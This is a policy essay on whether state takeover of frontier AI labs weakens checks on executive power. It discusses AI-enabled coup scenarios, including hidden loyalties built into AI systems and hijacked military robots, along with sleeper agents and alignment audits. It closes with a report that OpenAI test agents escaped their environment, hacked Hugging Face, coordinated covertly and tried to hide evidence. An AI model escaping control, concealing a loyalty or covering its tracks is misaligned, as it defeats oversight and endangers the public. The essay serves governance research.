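# Checks lost when frontier AI moves from competing firms into the state

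## The argument against handing frontier AI to the state

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2026 most of them are private American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some people want to nationalize frontier AI development, meaning that the state would take ownership or binding operational control of it. Milder schemes, often called soft nationalization, leave the labs in private hands but give the state some control over them through contracts, licences, shares or security rules.

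The case for a takeover rests largely on legitimacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to be at first the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies settled long ago that elected governments should control the military. He writes that a chief executive who owned such a system might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff's help because AI would by then be doing most of their work. The state has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have lasted for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that the government will step in whether anyone likes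 it or not, but most of the chapter argues that it should.

In November 2026 Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes about national security, made a left-wing case for a public takeover. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* he calls the labs' technology a weapon of mass destruction and says that who holds it is a question of sovereignty. He wants the public to take the companies from their owners and pay nothing. To do this, he proposes using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Critics of a takeover start from the fact that this plan would pass the power to the President.

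### The counterargument in steps

Different writers defend different parts of the case against a takeover. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Whoever holds decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to overpower rivals at home or abroad, can misuse it. This is as true of a president as of a chief executive.
2. The executive (in the United States, the President and those who answer to the President) already commands soldiers, prosecutors and surveillance agencies, and can keep much of what they do secret.
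3. While the labs are private, the executive needs the cooperation of organisations it does not own. They can bargain, delay or refuse.
4. A takeover ends that need.
5. It also weakens four outside checks: rival labs, staff who can leave or speak out, investors, and the press.
6. The checks that remain inside the state, such as courts and Congress, do not make up the loss.
7. Private plurality, meaning several independent, privately owned labs of similar capability, is therefore a safeguard against misuse.

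Aschenbrenner would accept the opening premise, since his fear of a chief executive's coup depends on it. Unlike the critics, he thinks the state's own checks are enough. He points out that the United States restrains its nuclear forces through one chain of command and the institutions around it, not by letting private companies keep their own arsenals.

Critics reasonably reply that a nuclear arsenal cannot police a city or run a ministry, so a president who wanted to seize power at home would still need thousands of people to go along. AI might do those people's work, which would allow an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Generals can protect the constitution by refusing illegal orders only if those orders cannot be carried out without them. The same reasoning is also grounds for concern about private labs, because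 a chief executive with decisive AI capability could also do without human helpers.

The claim that the executive needs the labs' cooperation is also weaker than it looks. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export control directive, as Avcioglu (2026) recounts in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. Anthropic restored access only after the government gave clearance. The government owned no part of the company at the time. But stopping a lab from selling a model is easier than making it build one for a purpose its staff reject, and the counterargument depends mostly on labs resisting demands to build.

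Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, hold this view with little confidence. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they call the overall question very unclear. They would reconsider if, for example, several projects proved impossible to secure against theft. They also think that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. They lean against a merger because a single project could later drop any internal checks it had adopted as policy, whereas competing projects restrain one another whether or not anyone in charge approves.

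Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has no such doubts. In June 2026 he rejected both outright government ownership and small equity stakes. Much of his case is economic. He argues that officials would pick winners, firms would focus on pleasing politicians, and the United States would lose the dynamism that put it ahead of its competitors. He also argues that officials with influence over AI companies would pressure them to change their models' outputs, much as officials have threatened broadcasters over their coverage. Only the argument about speech bears directly on the abuse of state power, because a takeover that slowed innovation could still make a coup less likely. Thierer's certainty is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the view that having several private AI firms is a safeguard.

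### Who owns the labs, and how many there are

Hadshar and Davidson write about the number of projects, and Thierer about who owns them. The two can vary separately, but the debate often treats them as one question, partly because Aschenbrenner's plan would change both by merging the leading labs and putting the government in charge.

| | Private ownership | State ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs | The American AI industry in 2026 | Los Alamos and Livermore, the rival US nuclear weapons design laboratories |
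| One lab | AT&T's telephone monopoly for much of the twentieth century; in AI, a company whose lead nobody else can close | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

The last of these has official backers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

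Centralization, the reduction of several frontier projects to one, removes rivals whether the owner is public or private. If OpenAI bought every competitor, nobody outside it would have both the skill and the commercial motive to examine its systems, but it would still have private investors and be independent of the President. State ownership of several labs would preserve rivalry but remove that independence. Los Alamos and Livermore scientists can find fault with each other's designs, but both laboratories serve the same government. Evidence that competition exposes wrongdoing therefore supports having several labs but does not show that they must be private.

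The number of frontier AI projects and how close each one is to the government influence each other. A government has limited attention, and there is only one President, so Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to become more closely integrated with the government than any one of several would. A private monopoly in frontier AI might therefore not stay independent of the state for long.

### What a check needs in order to work

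A check is an actor outside the leader's control who can learn of misuse and then expose, delay, penalize or stop it.

The actor needs to know about the misuse. Some misuse is obvious, but someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and anyone without technical expertise and access to the system could miss it. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could install a secret loyalty more easily because fewer independent experts would be able to find it.

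A check on a leader must be independent, so that the leader cannot dismiss, prosecute or bankrupt it at will. It must also control something the leader wants or fears losing, such as labour, money, computing power, votes or reputation. Finally, it needs enough time to take effect. Aschenbrenner imagines a period in which the situation changes every week and a lead of months could decide a war. A lawsuit that takes two years would be useless in such a period, even if the court ruled correctly.

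Very few actors have all four. An engineer may know exactly what a model does but have no way to stop its use. A journalist may be fully independent but know nothing until an engineer comes forward. An investor can withhold money but is often the last to learn of trouble. Checks therefore tend to depend on several actors, with one supplying the knowledge and another the power to act on it, so a takeover that silenced only the engineers would also leave the press unable to act as a check. These checks can also weaken without a takeover. If AI comes to do most of a lab's research, a staff walkout will do little to hurt the lab's leader, whoever owns it.

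### From small stakes to seizure

Proposals differ widely in how much control they would give the state. OpenAI's would give it the least. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. According to Avcioglu's account of that report, a government investment vehicle would hold equal stakes in other leading developers, possibly Anthropic, Google and Meta. Altman presented the idea as a way to share the profits of AI with the public. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and days later PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that Anthropic had held no talks with the White House about a stake.

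The size of a government stake is an unreliable measure of control, even though a 5 percent shareholder cannot outvote the rest. At U.S. Steel, the government has a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, and Thierer reports that the administration used its position to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The Financial Times thought the AI stakes would probably require congressional approval, as Eastern Eye noted in *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. But by December 2026 the administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, including roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without asking Congress, according to a Cato Institute analysis that CBS News cited in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. President Trump was also reportedly weighing a stake in Nvidia, whose chips are central to AI development. Influence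 over Nvidia could reach many labs at once without the government buying shares in any of them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would use licences instead of shares. Under the framework she released in October 2026, which is not yet a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and a new approval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) lists further conditions: federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, and board seats for a union representative, a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate. The licence would give the state strong leverage over the company. The board seats would give new people inside knowledge of the company and a vote on its decisions.

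Senator Bernie Sanders goes further in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts would have to issue new shares until a public fund held half their equity, which would halve each existing owner's portion. Sanders's office describes the aim as public control as well as public income in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and place its representatives on company boards. The President would appoint the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders submit, subject to Senate confirmation, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies.

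Beyond half ownership lies outright control. The administration has already sought that elsewhere: in July the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, demanded 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, which refused, according to a Reuters report that the Cato Institute discusses in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*. For AI, the far end of the scale is Aschenbrenner's merged project and Ackerman's confiscation. The likely effects on the four outside checks are these:

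| Proposal | Rival labs | Staff | Investors | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent stakes | Remain, with one shareholder in common | Little change | Slightly diluted | Little change |
| Jayapal's charters | Remain, but need renewal | Gain a union seat on the board | Remain | Little change |
| Sanders's 50 percent fund | Remain; the commission may not coordinate them | Still private employees, with diluted shares | Lose half their voting weight | Gains a public record of the fund's votes |
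| Aschenbrenner's Project | Merge into one | Face vetting, monitoring and limits on leaving | May remain, as in a defence contractor | Loses sources to secrecy |
| Ackerman's confiscation | Remain only if the state keeps them apart | Answer to the state | Gone, without payment | Depends on secrecy rules |

None of the AI proposals had become law by December 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave Sanders's bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they remain short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes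 that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the share transfer as unconstitutional.

Sanders's fund would own half of every large lab, yet it would leave more outside checks in place than Aschenbrenner's Project, which might not require the state to own any shares. Merger and secrecy weaken the checks that rivals, staff and the press provide more than state ownership does. Ownership matters mainly because of who casts the votes, which in Sanders's bill depends on the limit on removing commissioners. Without that limit, a President could replace them and direct half the votes in every large American lab.

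## How state control joins AI to military command

American presidents already have vast legal authority. A state AI project could let them use it without the human cooperation that critics of a takeover see as a safeguard.

### What the executive already controls

The President is commander in chief of the armed forces and appoints the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies. The President also appoints the leaders of the Justice Department, where federal prosecutors work, and courts generally will not review a decision to leave a law unenforced. The executive also decides which national security information to classify, so Congress often depends on the executive for the facts it needs for oversight.

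Emergencies enlarge these powers. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a law about trading with wartime enemies. The United States had more than 40 continuing national emergencies in 2025, according to *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture by Alan Rozenshtein (2025) published by the Institute for Law and AI. Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, finds that courts usually defer to a president who invokes an emergency or national security, with a few famous exceptions.

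Even so, Rozenshtein thinks the real limit on presidents has always been practical. The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees and some 400 agencies, and no one can watch them all. Civil servants can delay an order, misread it, quietly resist it or never learn what the President wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

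### What a state AI project would add

A state project could put weapons research, cyber offence, strategic advice and automated labour under the same command as the army. The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar and Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden. What follows draws on it to describe whose cooperation a president could do without.

| Capability | Whose cooperation a president needs today | What might replace it |
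|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Engineers, contractors and factory workers, any of whom could reveal the work | AI that designs weapons and robots that build them |
| Cyber offence | Skilled operators in military and intelligence units | AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in many systems at once |
| Strategic advice | Lawyers, pollsters and aides, who may object or resign | AI that plans campaigns and searches for legal loopholes |
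| Automated labour | Soldiers, police officers and civil servants | Autonomous weapons and AI systems that do officials' work |

Automated labour would matter most, because an unlawful order does no harm unless someone carries it out. Strategic advice alone would matter least, since a president would still need people to carry out even a brilliant plan.

Cyber offence becomes more useful to someone plotting a coup as machines replace soldiers, because soldiers can't be hacked. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the strongest hacking tools for themselves while robots gradually replace soldiers. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Forethought accepts that hacking could not enable a coup today, because military systems depend too much on people and too few are autonomous.

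Weapons research could get around that limit by creating a new force. Building an army today takes years and many workers, so other people notice. If AI did the design and robots did the manufacturing, a head of state might use the ordinary purchasing system to build a personal guard before anyone outside understood its purpose.

### Why a ruler needs followers

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and their leaders all needed human supporters. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a leader might need to automate only part of the armed forces.

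One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A leader has to earn and keep soldiers' allegiance, but a developer could train AI systems to obey one person without fail. A president has a legitimate reason to ask for something close to this, because the commander in chief is supposed to give the army its orders. In a scenario Forethought describes, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders. War or the threat of war makes this mistake more likely, because commanders want the robots quickly and have less patience with objections.

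Secret loyalties in AI systems are another risk factor. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to install them, so a government takeover of AI development could endanger the President as well as strengthen the office. In its scenario "Project Prometheus", the US government merges frontier development in 2030 under a director called Nathan Reeves. He replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The armed forces test the systems, find nothing and deploy them. No outside organisation has the skill to detect the loyalty, because the project is ahead of all its competitors. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

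The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If everyone had AI of similar strength, a plotter's opponents could use it to defend themselves. A government that merged the labs might gain a lead of many years over everyone else in the country, and security rules would give senior officials a reason to keep the strongest systems to themselves. Exclusive access also makes the other risk factors worse. A president could ask the AI how to persuade the armed forces to adopt loyal systems, and then whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

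### A coup by legal-looking steps

In Forethought's "executive coup" scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, a move many people would support. He obtains sole personal use of a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party then wins landslide elections with messages the AI tailored to each audience. Using a government system for a party's campaign would probably be illegal in the United States, but voters would see only the advertisements, not how they were made.

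After the elections, the head of state uses AI to watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. Some may have broken the law. A judge who saw one case at a time might find nothing wrong with any of the prosecutions, even if the government ignored the same offences by its allies.

The head of state then plainly breaks the law by launching a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure. He blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. If AI systems do all the work, no human operator can confess. By the time he dissolves the legislature and installs his own governing body, he has so much influence over public opinion that he meets no meaningful opposition.

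The scenario depends heavily on persuasion. A US president has no power to dissolve Congress, so the ending requires officials and the public to accept an openly unconstitutional act, and the scenario assumes that AI could persuade enough of them to accept it. The false attribution could also be exposed, because foreign intelligence services and private security firms could investigate the attack themselves.

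All this rests on assumed capabilities, and nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup. Hadshar, Davidson and Finnveden assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, which they wrote in April 2025 was far beyond existing systems. They also assume that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies. Their scenarios explain how a coup might work if those assumptions hold, but they are not evidence that one would succeed.

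### More power with the AI that already exists

Rozenshtein starts from weaker assumptions. He thinks AI could transform the presidency with tools that exist today or will within a few years, and that most of what he fears would fit within current constitutional law. He describes five mechanisms. Four would widen what a president can do:

- **Emergency powers.** Wars and crises used to end, and the special powers they justified mostly receded. AI could let foreign attackers threaten power grids and banks continually, which would justify a permanent emergency. A crisis might pass in 48 hours while the surveillance that the President ordered during it stayed in place.
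- **Perfect enforcement.** Prosecutors and police have always had to choose which offences to pursue. Congress wrote harsh penalties knowing this. An AI system that found every visa overstay and started a case against each person would apply the law with a severity Congress never intended.
- **Information dominance.** The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Cost used to restrict it, but AI could send a personal message to every citizen for almost nothing and drown out a congressional investigation.
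- **National security secrecy.** Nobody can fully explain why an advanced AI system made a particular decision, and classification keeps most outsiders from examining it at all. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box". Military AI may also act too fast for anyone to intervene.

Rozenshtein illustrates the speed problem with a hypothetical cyber operation. In it, a US military system detects a foreign intrusion before dawn and disables the attacker's networks within about three minutes. The President learns of it over breakfast. Rozenshtein uses the story to show how Congress loses its say, but the President has no say in the operation either. AI can therefore make the executive branch more powerful without making the President more powerful within it.

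His fifth mechanism would strengthen the President's personal control. Under the theory of the "unitary executive", the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to direct everyone in the executive branch. No president has managed this. Rozenshtein imagines a model that learns the President's preferences from speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it, and it could even supply a presidential opinion on matters the President had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. The powers listed above would then serve one person's wishes much more reliably.

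He has some evidence that this process has begun. In early 2025 the administration asked federal employees to accept new conditions or resign, and the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort their replies. Sorting replies is still far from running agencies on a simulated president's opinions. The legal part of the argument is also a forecast, since judges who tolerate selective enforcement by people might object to total enforcement by machines.

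### One President's limited attention

Forethought expects AI developers to work closely with the government even if they remain private. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project would get more of the President's limited attention. It would also gain resources besides AI, such as the state's money and security services, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

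Rozenshtein estimates that even the most policy-minded presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues. A merged AI project would easily be one of them. A president would find it much harder to follow the training decisions and staff disputes of half a dozen labs.

The protection that comes from a president's limited attention may not last. If AI can supply a president's opinion on thousands of minor questions, it can also help the President keep track of several labs. Having more projects would then do less to limit White House involvement in them. The limited-attention argument is strongest while presidents still have to rely on human aides.

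### What ownership adds

The executive can already buy a great deal of AI. The Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. According to Rozenshtein, Project Maven, the department's AI system for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. Some suppliers cannot withhold their models from the government. Meta had released Llama for anyone to download, so it could not stop the government from using the model on federal employees' emails.

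Presidents can also influence companies the state does not own. Lau and colleagues recount that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026, and that the company reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board directly. In a serious emergency, a president could try to compel companies under the Defense Production Act.

This weakens the case against nationalization, because all five of Rozenshtein's mechanisms could work with AI that the government bought. His lecture supports limits on how the executive uses AI, whoever builds it. To use it to defend private labs, a critic has to show that ownership would give the executive something it could not get by buying AI.

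The most important power a government gains by owning an AI developer is control over training. A government that only buys a model gets one whose developer has already decided what it will refuse to do, and Forethought notes that the government cannot rewrite the supplier's terms of service on its own. If it owned the developer, it could order a different model. However effective a private supplier's refusal might be, a state project would have no outside supplier to refuse.

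Ownership would also make exclusive access easier. Private labs earn money by selling their models widely, so the government's opponents can usually buy models similar to the government's. A state project could keep its best systems secret without losing customers. These advantages come from control more than from legal title, so a contract that let officials direct a lab's training and forbade it to sell to others would have much the same effect.

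A state takeover of frontier AI would reduce the danger of a chief executive using a private lab to attempt a coup. Forethought opposes letting private companies pursue powerful AI weapons research without substantial government oversight. But it also lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. At present the President commands the military but must get the models from private companies, whose chief executives have no army. A state project would put the models and the military under one chain of command.

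### Whether officials would resist

Defenders of a state takeover can argue that the project would still need engineers, data-centre operators and military testers, and that a president who wanted to misuse it would have to overcome any resistance from them. Aschenbrenner expects generals to refuse illegal orders, and Rozenshtein's description of the bureaucracy partly supports that expectation.

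AI systems might also refuse orders. Forethought does not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, and it thinks there will be pressure to make them obey the law, particularly in the armed forces, where new systems will face close scrutiny. If developers succeeded, the machines that replaced soldiers could still refuse illegal orders, as a soldier with a conscience might.

Employees who object and AI that refuses illegal orders could both fail to check a president. In another Forethought scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, which removes the employees most likely to object, and he keeps replacing people with AI. If the AI is instead built to refuse illegal orders, somebody has to decide what it should do when the President and the courts disagree about the law.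 In a state project, the people making that decision would probably answer to the President.

Timing makes resistance even harder. Officials have the most power early on, while the project cannot run without them, but at that stage each step looks lawful and gives them little reason to refuse. By the time illegal orders come, AI may be doing much of the officials' work.

### What the White House has built since September 2026

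The Trump administration has brought AI policy together under officials who already oversee intelligence, defence and law enforcement, though it has not created a state AI project. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and an accord with leading AI companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

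Days later Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence only in August. Fortune reported the announcement on 4 October in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's appointment also put him in charge of discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

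The Super Intelligence Force brings together much of the executive power that critics worry about. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law; the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

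The force has little formal power of its own. It coordinates agencies and makes recommendations, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as a research laboratory. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The White House said the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safeguards). The force's leaders have told the companies that they will not tolerate late reports. The leaders will also consider whether the law should require reporting.

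The Justice Department has the legal powers that Clayton's force lacks. On 5 November it announced its own task force to organise civil and criminal cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, this group is the department's main contact with Clayton's force and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open AI investigations or seek charges. A lab that ignored Clayton's warnings would also have reason to worry about prosecutors.

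On 3 December the force's members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have board committees review their compliance by the January date.

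The labs still own their models, choose how to train them and sell them to other customers, so the executive has not gained the control a takeover would give it. But the force could help a president overcome limited attention, because a small group of senior officials now follows the leading labs for him. The planned reporting system would give those officials early knowledge of the labs' failures without giving outsiders any information about how the officials themselves use AI.

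The force's report must cover civil liberties, but it will go to Trump and Wiles. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has objected that Congress has not authorized the force. Her party will control both chambers from January 2027, and its members have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

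## Rival labs: what they can expose and what they cannot stop

Congress and the courts can act on a misuse of frontier AI only if somebody tells them about it. The people best able to spot it often work at another AI company. They train similar models, so they can judge which of a competitor's claims are plausible and what odd behaviour might mean. They also have a commercial motive to report it, because a competitor's disgrace may bring them customers.

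In their 2024 comparison of one Western AGI project with several, Hadshar and Davidson describe how competition gives labs reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their competitors. It also rewards labs for building safer systems, if customers want them. Hadshar and Davidson call this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which labs neglect safety to get ahead.

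Customers reward safety only when they can recognise it. A law firm will notice if a model keeps inventing court cases, but it has no easy way to tell whether the model has a secret loyalty. Commercial pressure therefore pushes labs to fix hidden faults only after an expert has exposed them.

If the labs merged into one project, the experts could keep their jobs, and Hadshar and Davidson expect that teams inside it might still race each other. But the teams would answer to the same leader, who could keep a damaging discovery secret.

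### Auditing a rival's models

Experts would look for a secret loyalty through an alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. The developer may have trained the model to behave well during tests, so watching its behavior isn't enough. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups therefore recommends giving auditors access to the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally to the training code, the record of changes to that code, and other logs.

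In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and building it took a lot of technical work. The need for human help would disappear if AI took over the research, since an executive could then have AI systems insert the loyalty.

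By then auditors would need powerful AI of their own. Forethought worries that they would miss a secret loyalty if their tools were much weaker than the lab's. A rival at the frontier could supply tools of similar strength, but if there were only one project, nobody outside it would have them. The project could not reliably audit itself either, because its auditing systems might share the secret loyalty.

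Labs would be reluctant to show their code and data to a direct competitor. A more practical arrangement is for an independent auditor to inspect each lab using several labs' models, so that rivals supply the tools without seeing each other's trade secrets.

If an army bought AI from several labs, the labs' models could also monitor each other after deployment, which would limit the harm from a secret loyalty in any one of them. Forethought adds that buying weapons from several manufacturers would not be enough if they all used the same lab's AI to design them, because that lab could compromise every design.

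Buyers may not keep this variety. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officers can choose among several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. A few officials with access to the best hacking tools break into that system and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The other suppliers remain in business, but too few officers consult their systems to make a difference.

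### Competition for customers

Competition gives labs more reason to sell their models widely, which works against exclusive access. Hadshar and Davidson expect competing labs to offer better AI sooner, to more people and at lower prices than a single project would.

Competition does less to spread the abilities that would help most in a coup. Forethought expects labs to keep advanced hacking and weapons research from the public for safety reasons. Even ordinary models reach customers months after the lab's own staff start using them. That delay matters little while progress is slow, but if AI starts to speed up AI research, a few months' delay could leave customers with far less capable models than the lab's staff have.

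### A worked example: one lab or four

Simple arithmetic shows why rivals are better at exposing misuse than preventing it. The probabilities here are invented for illustration, since no study has measured them. Suppose a country has either one frontier lab or four that act independently.

Suppose an official misuses AI, and each lab has an independent 30 percent chance of detecting and exposing it. With four labs, the chance that none exposes it is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so the chance that at least one does is 76 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single lab.

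Suppose the official wants a lab to build something improper, and each lab has a 50 percent chance of refusing. If there is only one lab, it blocks the plan half the time. With four labs, the official can ask each in turn and needs only one to agree. The chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

Some improper orders need every lab to comply. An order to cut an opposition party off from AI fails if even one lab keeps selling to it. If each lab independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of four refuses is 94 percent. Having more labs therefore makes refusal more likely to defeat an order to withhold something, but less likely to defeat an order to build something, since one willing lab is enough to build it.

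The labs themselves may also be dangerous. If each lab's leaders independently have a 5 percent chance of misusing their power, the chance that at least one lab does so rises from 5 percent with one lab to about 19 percent with four (1 − 0.95⁴).

| Outcome | One lab | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lab exposes an official's misuse | 30% | 76% |
| Every lab refuses an order that needs only one willing lab | 50% | 6% |
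| At least one lab refuses an order that needs every lab | 50% | 94% |
| Some lab misuses its own power | 5% | 19% |
| Some lab misuses its own power and no rival notices | 5% | 7% |

The last row combines the chance of abuse with the chance of detection. Three rivals can catch a lab that misuses its power, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 0.34. Across four labs, the chance of at least one unnoticed abuse is about 7 percent, slightly worse than the 5 percent for a single lab with no rivals. Four labs would do better than one if each rival's chance of noticing were above about 37 percent. The quality of detection therefore matters as much as the number of labs. The row also leaves out how much damage an abuser could do, which would probably be less if three other labs had AI of similar strength.

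These figures assume that the labs act independently. Suppose instead that the official can issue a single secrecy order that silences all four labs half the time. The chance of exposure falls from 76 percent to 38 percent. With only one lab, the same order would leave a 15 percent chance, so having four still helps. But if the order worked more than about 60 percent of the time, four labs would be less likely to expose anything than one lab that nobody could silence.

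### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had already been hacking through other systems unnoticed for two months.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but could not identify the model behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

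OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents when Hugging Face disclosed it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, dates that discovery to 20 July. OpenAI announced it the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then about ten days had passed since the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

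Critics of a takeover can fairly cite this as a case of an outside company exposing a failure that a leading lab had missed. But it is better evidence for the value of independence than of competition, because Hugging Face was OpenAI's victim, not a rival frontier lab that had been inspecting its work. Hugging Face found the intrusion because the agents were on its servers, and it could publish because it owned the evidence and did not need OpenAI's permission.

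It also shows little about deliberate misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A leader hiding a secret loyalty would try to leave no trace on another company's computers.

Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the rival AI start-up Thinking Machines, joined the calls for more information by asking OpenAI to publish a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking or whether its subordinate agents had drifted from its goals. Few outsiders would have thought to ask that, and Schulman may have done so partly because he co-founded OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also called for more detail and for more openness about how AI companies use their own AI internally.

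On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The report appeared on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### What the outside investigators could see

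OpenAI set other limits. According to The Indian Express, three researchers spent a total of six days at the company's headquarters and could read the agents' logs only there. They didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. Even so, their report was the most comprehensive account of the incident then available. It described how the agents used a hidden message board to coordinate the attack and tried to cover up evidence.

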